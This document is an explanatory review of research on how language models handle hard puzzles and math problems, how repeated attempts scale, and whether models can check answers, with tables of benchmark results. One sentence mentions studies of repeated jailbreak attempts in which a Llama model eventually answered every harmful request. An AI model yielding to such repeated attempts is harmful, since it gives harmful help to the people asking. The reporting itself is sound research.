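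A rebuttal, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), followed within days. Its human author credited most of the writing to Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The rebuttal made three main objections.

The first objection was about output length. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens per move is more text than these models could produce in one answer. But eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Length becomes a problem at eight disks only if the model rewrites the whole list at each step, which would take more than 300,000 tokens. So the objection clearly holds for the largest puzzles, but whether it holds for the puzzles where the collapse began depends on how the models wrote out their moves.

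The second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, there is no solution, and the Apple team had counted every failure on these puzzles against the models. This was a mistake in the experiment, but it doesn't explain why the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings.

The third objection was that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, so solving it requires no search, whereas River Crossing has short solutions but many plausible wrong moves. Later evidence supports this objection. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) found that the number of moves in a solution explained about 9% of the variation in difficulty among logic puzzles, while how far a computer could compress the solution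 explained 39%.

Two later studies tried to settle the matter. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the length problem, but they still failed at around eight disks. When it left out the impossible River Crossing puzzles, though, models could solve ones with more than a hundred pairs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) let models solve the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks by making one move at a time and seeing the resulting position, but this didn't delay the collapse in their performance either.

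So the models of 2025 did fail at the Tower of Hanoi, but much of their apparent failure on River Crossing was not real. Even on the Tower of Hanoi, the success rate can drop suddenly to zero without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, it completes five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. This can't be the full explanation, because it doesn't account for the shorter answers on harder puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi also has a method that any programming textbook gives, so a model that fails at it has failed to carry out a known procedure accurately, which is weak evidence about whether it can find solutions that nobody knows how to reach.

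### Sudoku and other logic puzzles in 2026

Sudoku requires search, and language models were slow to master it. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about ten puzzles. The models wrote out intermediate steps until they reached their length limit and never returned a finished grid.

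The most recent scores are on Sudoku-Extreme, a large collection of puzzles that need long chains of deduction. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles. In October Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of 50 puzzles, a big improvement even allowing for the small sample.

The same work describes a specialised network that solves 99.999% of 422,786 test puzzles after training on only 1,000. It has 800,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whereas large language models have many billions. For each cell, the program keeps a list of the digits that are still possible, and the network crosses out the ones it classifies as impossible. If that doesn't finish the puzzle, the program picks a cell, guesses a digit and runs the network again. When the network detects a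 contradiction, the program starts over. This is roughly how SAT solvers work, except that the network learned its deductions from examples and can make mistakes. A network of this type, trained on a related puzzle with grids of up to 36 cells, solved only half of the 60-cell grids and gave wrong answers to 31% of them.

Waugh's benchmark covers twenty kinds of logic puzzle, including sudoku, each with exactly one solution. GPT-5.2 solved 27.0% of 300 puzzles in a single answer at maximum reasoning effort, and 0.33% with reasoning switched off. Waugh then let models place marks one at a time and ask a program which rules the current board violated. On the 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 tried both ways, its success rate rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning improved much less, from 28.6% to 33.3%. The program never suggested a move, so the gain came from catching errors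 early. GPT-5.2's step-by-step attempts cost about $10 each, and the longest attempt by any model lasted over 14 hours.

### Letting the model use a solver

Conventional programs could already solve the puzzles in all these experiments, which is how the researchers knew the answers. So a language model's failure on a 50-variable formula does not mean that an AI system that can run software would also fail.

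In 2024, Hazra's team asked GPT-4 only to translate the menu puzzles into the input format of MiniSat, a SAT solver, which then solved them. Accuracy, which had been about 10% in the hard region, rose to nearly 100% at every ratio. Because MiniSat does the searching, this score measures whether GPT-4 can restate a problem correctly, not whether it can find a solution. Outside an experiment, the model would also have to recognise that a problem suits a solver. *MathConstraint* (2026) argues that knowing when to hand a problem over matters at least as much as the reasoning.

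A harder test is to have the model write the solver. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, paired twelve NP-complete problems with close relatives that have fast methods. Colouring a map so that neighbours differ is NP-complete with three colours, for example, but easy with two. Each model had to write one Python program per problem, without running it first, and the program had to pass every test within a time limit. These are the scores of the three strongest models, in per cent:

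| Model | 3-SAT | 2-SAT | Three colours | Two colours | All NP-complete | All easy relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9 | 97.4 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 94.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 30.1 | 81.2 | 55.1 | 99.5 | 62.6 | 90.5 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 48.3 | 88.3 | 49.5 | 100.0 | 57.8 | 90.3 |

Most of the gap seems to have a more ordinary cause than NP-completeness. If exponential running time were the main obstacle, more time should have helped, but multiplying the time limit by ten raised accuracy on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Crashed programs were the largest group of failures, at 44%, and nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or unfinished code. Gemma-3-27B, a much weaker model overall, scored 78.7% on 3-SAT, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are also lower than they would be on plainly worded problems, because another AI model had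 repeatedly rewritten each problem to make a panel of models fail.

*CombEval* (2026) compares answers in words with answers in code on 1,500 counting problems, such as finding how many arrangements satisfy certain conditions. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models in both settings, so being good at one doesn't seem to make a model worse at the other.

### When there is no solution

Showing that a puzzle has no solution usually means ruling out every possibility, so researchers confirm it with a complete search. For example, *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) blocks a junction that every route through a maze must pass, then uses a program to explore the entire maze and confirm that no route is left.

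The bias that Zhang and colleagues found is worst here. Many of the general-purpose models almost never identified unsatisfiable formulas with more than a few dozen variables.

The same thing happens on problems that are not NP-complete. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2-SAT formulas built around a loop of implications. If x is true, a chain of steps forces x to be false, and if x is false, another chain forces it to be true. Following the chains is enough to show that there is no solution. With 5 clauses, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Next was right every time, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was right 92% of the time. With 100 clauses, their accuracy fell to 77% and 40%, and the accuracy of two of Microsoft's Phi reasoning models fell to zero.

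Meta's Llama 70B model recognised none of the 5-clause formulas as unsatisfiable. On one set of satisfiable 10-clause formulas, it correctly answered "satisfiable" every time, but its assignment worked in only 1.7% of cases. It evidently answered "satisfiable" by default, whether or not it had found a solution.

Reasoning models sometimes make the opposite error. Hazra and colleagues describe a case where both R1 and the newer GPT-4o declared a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. R1 was also better at telling that a formula had a solution than at producing one.

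### Being told which way the answer goes

A model that is told a solution exists can no longer fail by giving up and reporting that there is none. In principle, the hint helps little beyond that. It saves at most half the attempts, because a solver without it could spend half of them looking for a solution and the other half trying to prove that there isn't one. The hint is also not enough by itself, since every properly made sudoku has a solution and some models still solved none of 200.

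*Even more on AI and math*, a post on the AI Fails blog, has an anecdote about a hint on a real research problem. The author, a computer scientist, had posed two open problems in 2015, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made only partial progress on them when he tried it. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell gave the first problem to the same model and suggested that it try to prove NP-hardness first (roughly, that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP). The model produced a proof on the first try, after nearly an hour. O'Donnell didn't know the answer, but he suggested that direction because he thought the model was probably better at such proofs.

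The hint may explain the success, but so may luck or some other feature of the prompt. If the model's solve rate on this problem was 0.5 with or without the hint, one failed attempt followed by one success would happen a quarter of the time. Measuring the effect would take many attempts at many problems, with and without the hint.

The author found the seven-page proof so hard to follow that he tried to prove the result himself. He had failed when he was younger, but this time he found a two-page proof. He writes that it helped to know which way the problem would resolve.

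## What repeated attempts achieve

The simplest way to get more out of a language model is to let it try again. Suppose there is a sound checker, and each attempt starts afresh from the same prompt, so that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

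If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of being correct, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and five thousand give about 99%. In general, about 3/p attempts are enough for a 95% chance. If p is zero, repeated attempts will never produce a correct answer.

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k from those. It seems natural to put c/n in place of p, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased estimate (it is too low on average). They use a different formula, in which C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n:

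1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate of pass@k is the fraction of all groups of k attempts, drawn from the n attempts made, that contain at least one correct attempt. For example, in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki describes eleven independent attempts at a problem in arithmetic geometry, one of which was correct. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 252/462, or 45%, while the naive method, 1 − (10/11)^5, gives 38%.

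Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. For one smaller model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for a hundred. The higher temperature must have lowered the solve rate on some problems and raised it on others, and the increases matter more when the model has many attempts.

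### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took this much further in *Large Language Monkeys*. They let open models make up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in school mathematics, harder competition mathematics, Lean proofs and programming contests. They also used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports where the model has to change a project's code so that its tests pass.

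On SWE-bench Lite, a model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score by any system at the time was 43%. Retrying a weak model could also be cheaper than using a strong one. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the set for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

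These gains depend on having a checker. On the competition mathematics, the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at a hundred attempts to 98.4% at ten thousand. The team also tried to pick one answer per problem without the answer key, using either a majority vote, which can't select a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts, or a second model that scored the answers. Over the same increase in attempts, the best accuracy they got rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

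Coverage can also exaggerate a model's ability. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got the right answer to 0.27% of the competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with ten thousand. The team marked only final answers, many of which are short numbers, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses. However, when the team read 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to school problems, the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. On the programming contests, where guessing is much harder, no Pythia model solved anything in ten thousand attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models' training text contained too little code.

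### Why coverage rises slowly

For any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. Coverage over a whole set of problems often improves much more slowly. At high coverage, the share of problems still unsolved tends to follow a power law, falling like k^(−b) for some constant b, so each doubling of the attempts removes the same fraction of the remaining problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how exponential improvement on each problem can produce a power law across the set.

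If the solve rates in a set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that a problem with solve rate p is still unsolved after k attempts, (1 − p)^k, averages 1/(k + 1). So 10% of the problems are still unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved still falls exponentially, but the easy problems tend to be solved early, and most of those left after k attempts have a solve rate below about 1/k.

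Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of problems with solve rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. A small b means many problems have tiny solve rates. They found this pattern in the data of Brown and colleagues, and in records of repeated attempts to jailbreak models into answering harmful requests. One Llama model was an exception. Its resistance fell faster than any power law because it answered every request within the permitted number of attempts, which left no tail of very hard cases to slow the decline.

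A steadily rising coverage curve therefore reflects the mix of problems in the set and does not guarantee that the model will solve any particular problem. If the model has no chance of solving some of them, the curve must flatten below 100%.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Now suppose the checker is no longer sound and accepts 1% of wrong answers as well as every correct one. If p = 0.001, a million attempts produce about 1,000 correct answers, all of which it accepts, and about 999,000 wrong ones, of which it accepts about 9,990. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct, and making more attempts doesn't change that percentage.

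*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random. In this example, the chance of submitting a correct answer is:

| Attempts | Sound checker | Checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

With few attempts, the flawed checker is nearly as good as a sound one because it checks few wrong answers. As the number of attempts grows, its results eventually stop improving. A second checker with the same error rate would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct to 91%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Running the same checker twice doesn't meet that condition.

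Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones at random only doubles the number of attempts needed.

Programmers usually check code by running tests, which miss some bugs. In *Inference Scaling FLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled many programs from each model, kept those that passed a short set of tests written by Chen and colleagues (about eight per problem), and ran a much longer set on them. Of the programs they kept, those by weaker models failed the longer set more often. Even with unlimited retries, some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

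Stroebl and colleagues then gave 1 point for a correct program and subtracted 4 for a faulty one that passed the short tests. With this scoring, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing is free. Retrying soon stops raising the score because a model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts. The remaining tasks are hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard task is more likely to be faulty. If the penalty for bugs is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

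### Picking the highest score

Many checkers score answers instead of marking them right or wrong, and the system submits the highest-scoring of N answers. This is called best-of-N selection. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) derives how much it gains when the score is only partly correlated with an answer's true quality.

They assume that scores and quality both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ between them. The quality of an answer is then ρ times its score, plus noise that is independent of the score. Choosing the highest score does nothing to the noise, which still averages zero. For large N, the highest of N scores is about √(2 ln N) on average, which gives:

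expected quality of the chosen answer ≈ ρ√(2 ln N)

An imperfect score needs about N^(1/ρ²) answers to match what a perfect score (ρ = 1) achieves with N. At ρ = 0.5 that is N⁴, so it would take 10,000 answers to match a perfect score with 10. This approximation overestimates the number needed when N is small. An exact calculation for the same case gives about 570 answers, which is still 57 times as many.

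Real scores can behave worse than this. In a small experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar trained a scorer that looked only at surface features of short programs. The programs it chose got better until N reached about 512 and then got worse. At N = 2,048, they produced 10% of the required outputs, compared with 83% for programs chosen by running them. With so many candidates, the top scores went to programs that the scorer badly overrated. In a larger version of the experiment, quality levelled off instead of falling, and AI models acting as judges did better than their low correlation predicted. The formula's numerical predictions are therefore unreliable when its assumptions don't hold, but better scorers did gain more from extra attempts in every test.

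### Frontier models on hard problems

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the benchmark, describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 of the problems. One run solved 29%, four together solved 39%, sixteen solved 45% and all 32 solved 46%, with each doubling adding less than the one before.

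Switching to other models helped somewhat. Together, all the runs Epoch had collected, from several developers, solved 57% of the problems, but most of those problems were solved by more than one group of runs. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, which solved 14 problems that no other system had. Epoch guessed that the models of October 2025 would solve less than 70% of the problems even with unlimited attempts.

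On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, newer models soon solved problems that earlier models had not solved in repeated attempts. In a single run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved four problems that no model had solved in any earlier run, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a pass@10 of 38% for the regular GPT-5.4, the same as GPT-5.4 Pro's headline score.

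McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied six models at the UK's AI Security Institute. They let each model submit answers repeatedly within one long attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised scores by 25 percentage points when the model was told after each try whether it was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. Splitting a fixed budget among separate attempts worked best for questions like these, and worst for tasks where the model works in a software environment that keeps its state. Newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't, and on most benchmarks they were also more consistent on the tasks they could solve.

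Few published experiments give costs for repeated attempts at open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra try to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures associated with Paul Erdős. Lean checked every proof. Astra resolved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
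| No. 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The fractions are rough because budgets and settings varied between attempts. The failures cost far more than the successes. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without resolving any. The total bill was over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of No. 74 contain three different arguments.

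### What a run of failures can show

One verified success proves that a system can find a solution, while failures only limit how high its solve rate could be. Epoch gave GPT-5 a hundred more attempts at each of ten FrontierMath problems that it had missed in all 32 runs, and every attempt failed. For any one of these problems, a hundred failures rule out a solve rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not a smaller one.

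Epoch AI illustrates this with a solution that takes ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. In that case p is 1/1,024, and the model needs 709 attempts for an even chance of success. If all ten problems were like that, there would still be a 38% chance that all thousand extra attempts failed. (Comparisons of pass@k before and after training have the same problem.) Stronger evidence gets expensive quickly. At $300 per attempt, ruling out a solve rate above 1% on a single problem takes 299 failures and costs about $90,000.

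Showing that the solve rate p is exactly zero is usually impossible. If a model gives every token some probability, it also gives every possible text some probability, so unlimited attempts would eventually produce any solution that can be written down. Random typing would too, but its solve rate is too small to be useful. Some sampling methods discard the least likely tokens at each step, so p can be exactly zero with one method even if it would be positive with another.

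The solve rate also depends on the token budget and tools. GPT-5's score on FrontierMath rose from 25% to 29% when Epoch let it use ten times as many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues increased the budget tenfold again, from one million tokens to ten million, and the solve rate rose by an average of 12 percentage points. However, they used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

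Repeated failure by one system is even weaker evidence about what other systems can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, twelve more than Astra had resolved. Many of the solutions came from the proofs that OpenAI released that month. At least five of the twelve were among the 56 conjectures on which Astra had failed in every attempt.

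## Whether models recognise correct answers

Repeated attempts help only if someone or something picks out a correct one. Lean can check formal proofs and a short program can check sudoku solutions, but most questions have no automatic checker. Developers therefore often ask a language model to judge the answers, sometimes the same model that wrote them.

Keeping only the answers a model judges correct can improve accuracy even when the model is worse at recognising correct answers than at producing them. The usual justification for this method is that recognising is easier. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, but its judgements are right only 80% of the time, for correct and wrong answers alike. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 72 of the 90 correct ones and 2 of the 10 wrong ones, so 97% of the accepted answers are correct. The method helps whenever the model accepts a larger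 share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure of how much a model's judgement is worth. Let f be the model that writes the answers and g the model that judges them, which may be the same model. J(f) is the average score of f's answers. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, this is just their accuracy. The generation-verification gap is:

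gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here û_g is the score that g gives an answer, and w turns that score into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers that g accepts and 0 for the rest. f[w(û_g)] is f with the probability of each answer multiplied by its weight, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With weights of 0 and 1, the gap is therefore the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

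For example, suppose a model works out 17 × 24 four times and gets 408, 398, 408 and 418. Two of the four answers are correct, so its accuracy is 50%. The model then judges each answer, accepts both 408s and the 418, and rejects the 398. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7%, and the gap is the difference of 16.7 percentage points. If the model had accepted all four answers, the gap would have been zero. If it had accepted both wrong answers and only one of the 408s, accuracy would have fallen to 33.3% and the gap would have been −16.7 points.

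A model that is right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one percentage point, however good its judgement. The relative gap corrects for this by dividing the gap on each question by the largest gap possible on that question, then averaging the results. In the example, the largest possible gap is 50 points, so the relative gap is one third.

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have learned only to predict text, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They drew 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems and had the models judge them. The smallest models sometimes answered correctly, but filtering answers by their own judgement did not improve their accuracy. Among larger models, the gain from filtering, measured relative to the errors available to remove, rose steadily with pre-training compute, at least when the judge wrote out its reasoning and then gave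 a score out of 10. The absolute gain did not rise steadily, because stronger models make fewer errors that filtering could remove.

Having models judge each other's answers had a much larger effect. On school mathematics, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, raised accuracy by a little over 2 points when it judged its own answers and by more than 20 points when it judged those of the smallest model, with half a billion. When the smallest model judged the largest model's answers, the largest model's accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points.

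There was almost no gap on trivia questions. The Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% of them correctly, but filtering the answers never raised accuracy by a full percentage point. The team had expected this, because someone who doesn't know a fact can't check it from memory either.

The sudoku results were more surprising. Wentworth would count sudoku as easy to check, and these puzzles had only four rows and four columns, which made a finished grid very easy to check, but most models gained nothing from judging their own grids. The largest Qwen-2 model was an exception. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the grids it accepted were correct. The team suspects the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but very little checked sudoku.

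### Evidence that models recognise answers poorly

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argued that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 sets of language tasks, including summaries, dialogue and common-sense questions. On ten sets, at least one model beat the people at writing answers but lost to them at choosing the right answer from a list. Both models did so on seven sets.

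GPT-4's accuracy in choosing correct answers depended heavily on how plausible the wrong options were. Asked to pick the correct summary of a news article, it was right every time when the other summaries were clearly off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well in both cases. GPT-4 also made mistakes about its own writing. It wrote a story that described years of sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

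The paradox is a claim about how models compare with people. A model can be worse than people at recognising good answers and still improve its results by filtering its own attempts.

In *Self-[In]Correct*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They drew several answers to each question from a model, then compared the score of a random answer with that of the answer the model picked as best. By their count, the model's pick did significantly better than the random one in only 2 of 56 tests. On school mathematics, Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 42.5% with random answers and 36.6% with the answers it picked.

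These tests could easily have missed a modest benefit. On school mathematics, a randomly picked GPT-4-turbo answer was already right 93.6% of the time, which left little room to improve, and the answers the model chose were right 94.3% of the time. The team also sampled at a fairly low temperature, which makes the candidates more alike, and when they all agree, it doesn't matter which one the model picks. The strongest models gained slightly on nearly every task. When the team replaced the wrong candidates with ones that were easier to reject, such as correct answers to unrelated trivia questions, the models chose clearly better than chance.

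In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain used newer models and harder problems, drawing eight answers to each of 86 problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems, but picked a correct one on only 41.9%. Majority voting didn't help much either, because the answers were too varied.

The 12.8-point difference measures how far the model falls short of a perfect checker. The generation-verification gap measures how much better the model does than having no checker, so it can be positive even when the shortfall is large. Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the improvement available from sampling. If this means the improvement over a single attempt, a single attempt was right about 35% of the time, and the model's judgement added about 7 points.

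The shortfall was larger for the stronger of the two models, and Jain concludes that it widens with capability. Two models from different developers are weak evidence for a trend. A larger shortfall is also compatible with the rise that Song and colleagues found, because a stronger model may remove a larger share of its errors while also producing more correct answers that it fails to pick.

### Facts that a model recognises but can't produce

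The first of these studies found no gap for trivia, but a later one found a large gap for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. They repeatedly asked each model to supply the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was correct. Every model learned to recognise the facts first, and for a while it could reliably confirm a fact that it could hardly ever produce.

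When the models went on to train on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. After training on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both as correct.

Large commercial models also recognise correct answers more reliably than they produce them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score half the time. It accepted the correct score in 80% of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88%. This comparison somewhat favours recognition, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no exact scores. GPT-5.4's recognition accuracy was still 34 points above guessing, out of a possible 50. More reasoning didn't close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept any statement, correct or not.

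The conflict with the trivia result probably arises because the answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues gave the models correct answers that they might never have produced themselves, while Song and colleagues had the models judge their own answers. A model that can't reliably recall a fact may still recognise the correct answer when someone else supplies it. But when it judges its own wrong answers, it relies on the same faulty memory that produced them.

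Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared nine kinds of task in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking answers helped more with 3-SAT, sudoku and school mathematics than with science, social science or common-sense questions. Checking a 3-SAT assignment requires no outside knowledge, but checking a claim about chemistry requires much the same knowledge as making it.

Checking also helped little with multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). A well-known shortcut for checking a matrix product is to multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and see whether the results agree, although Lu and colleagues say no shortcut exists. As with sudoku, models may not use a quick check even when there is one.

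Many disagreements over whether models recognise correct answers better than they generate them arise because people use different tests. Models seem good at recognition when the task has a simple check, or when the right answer is listed among wrong options that are easy to rule out. They seem much weaker when they have to find the flaw in their own most convincing mistake. This harder test is the relevant one for judging whether a model can use recognition to find something new, because the model will have generated the wrong candidates itself.

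### Self-critique and sound checkers

A model can also criticise its answer and try again, and keep doing this until it is satisfied. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle:

- In the Game of 24, one combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, one colours the points of a network so that no two joined points match.
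- Blocksworld is the block-stacking puzzle from the Apple experiments.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with misleading names for the objects and actions.

In one version GPT-4 judged its own answers, and in others a sound checker did. Each version allowed up to 15 rounds. The scores are percentages of 100 puzzles:

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 criticises itself | Checker says only "wrong" | Checker points out the first error | 15 fresh attempts with a checker |
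|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique made the results worse on three of the four puzzles, and a sound checker improved them on all four. The team argues that the benefit comes mostly from many guesses and a sound checker, because fresh attempts without feedback did about as well as attempts with detailed criticism. The comparison holds for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, but in ordinary Blocksworld, pointing out the first error clearly helped.

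Self-critique failed on graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected nearly everything. In a separate test of its judgement, it accepted only 6.5% of the wrong colourings but also rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. So when GPT-4 found a valid colouring, it would usually discard it for a worse one. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans, but its judgements were still right 80% of the time because most of the plans were wrong.

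The model's criticisms were often wrong as well. On graph colouring, it cited connections that weren't in the network. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equals 24 and then marked the expression as wrong.

Stechly and colleagues suspect that language models mostly retrieve something close to what they have seen before. If so, checking would not be particularly easier for them just because it takes fewer steps than solving. However, GPT-4's own judgement did improve its Blocksworld score, and the version tested predates models trained to reason at length.

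### Choosing a model to do the checking

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, many of them as both solvers and checkers. Their measure, verifier gain, predicts how much a system would improve if it kept drawing answers until the checker accepted one. It is much the same as the generation-verification gap with weights of 0 and 1. The predictions agreed well with the actual improvements in trials with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem.

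Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers by models in the same family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. Strong solvers were especially likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. The more similar the checker's written solutions were to those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

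Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. The finding that self-checking improves with pre-training came from older base models, whereas reasoning models already check themselves while they work. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 73% of the answers by DeepSeek models and 96% of those by Qwen3, compared with 1–2% for two older families. If a model has already corrected the errors it can detect, another check is unlikely to reveal many more.

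A model that is good at recognising errors can gain little from a separate check if it has already used that ability to produce a better answer.

A checker from another family also has to be good enough. When Jain replaced self-selection with selection by a stronger model from the other family, the score rose by 3.5 points. With a weaker one, it fell by 2.3. These changes are only weak evidence, because they amount to three and two problems out of 86. But they agree with the much larger differences in the Qwen-2 experiment, where using the half-billion-parameter model as a judge made results worse.

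### Accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. The difficulty of a question mainly affected how often the judging models accepted correct answers, while the strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected how often they rejected wrong ones.

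A model checking an answer often seems to solve the problem itself and compare results. On a hard problem, its own answer is likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a correct answer because the two differ. Being good at critiquing answers doesn't help much here if the model can't solve the problem.

To reject a wrong answer, a model has to find a flaw in it. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which makes the flaw easy to spot. A strong model may miss one case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the later steps look fine. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

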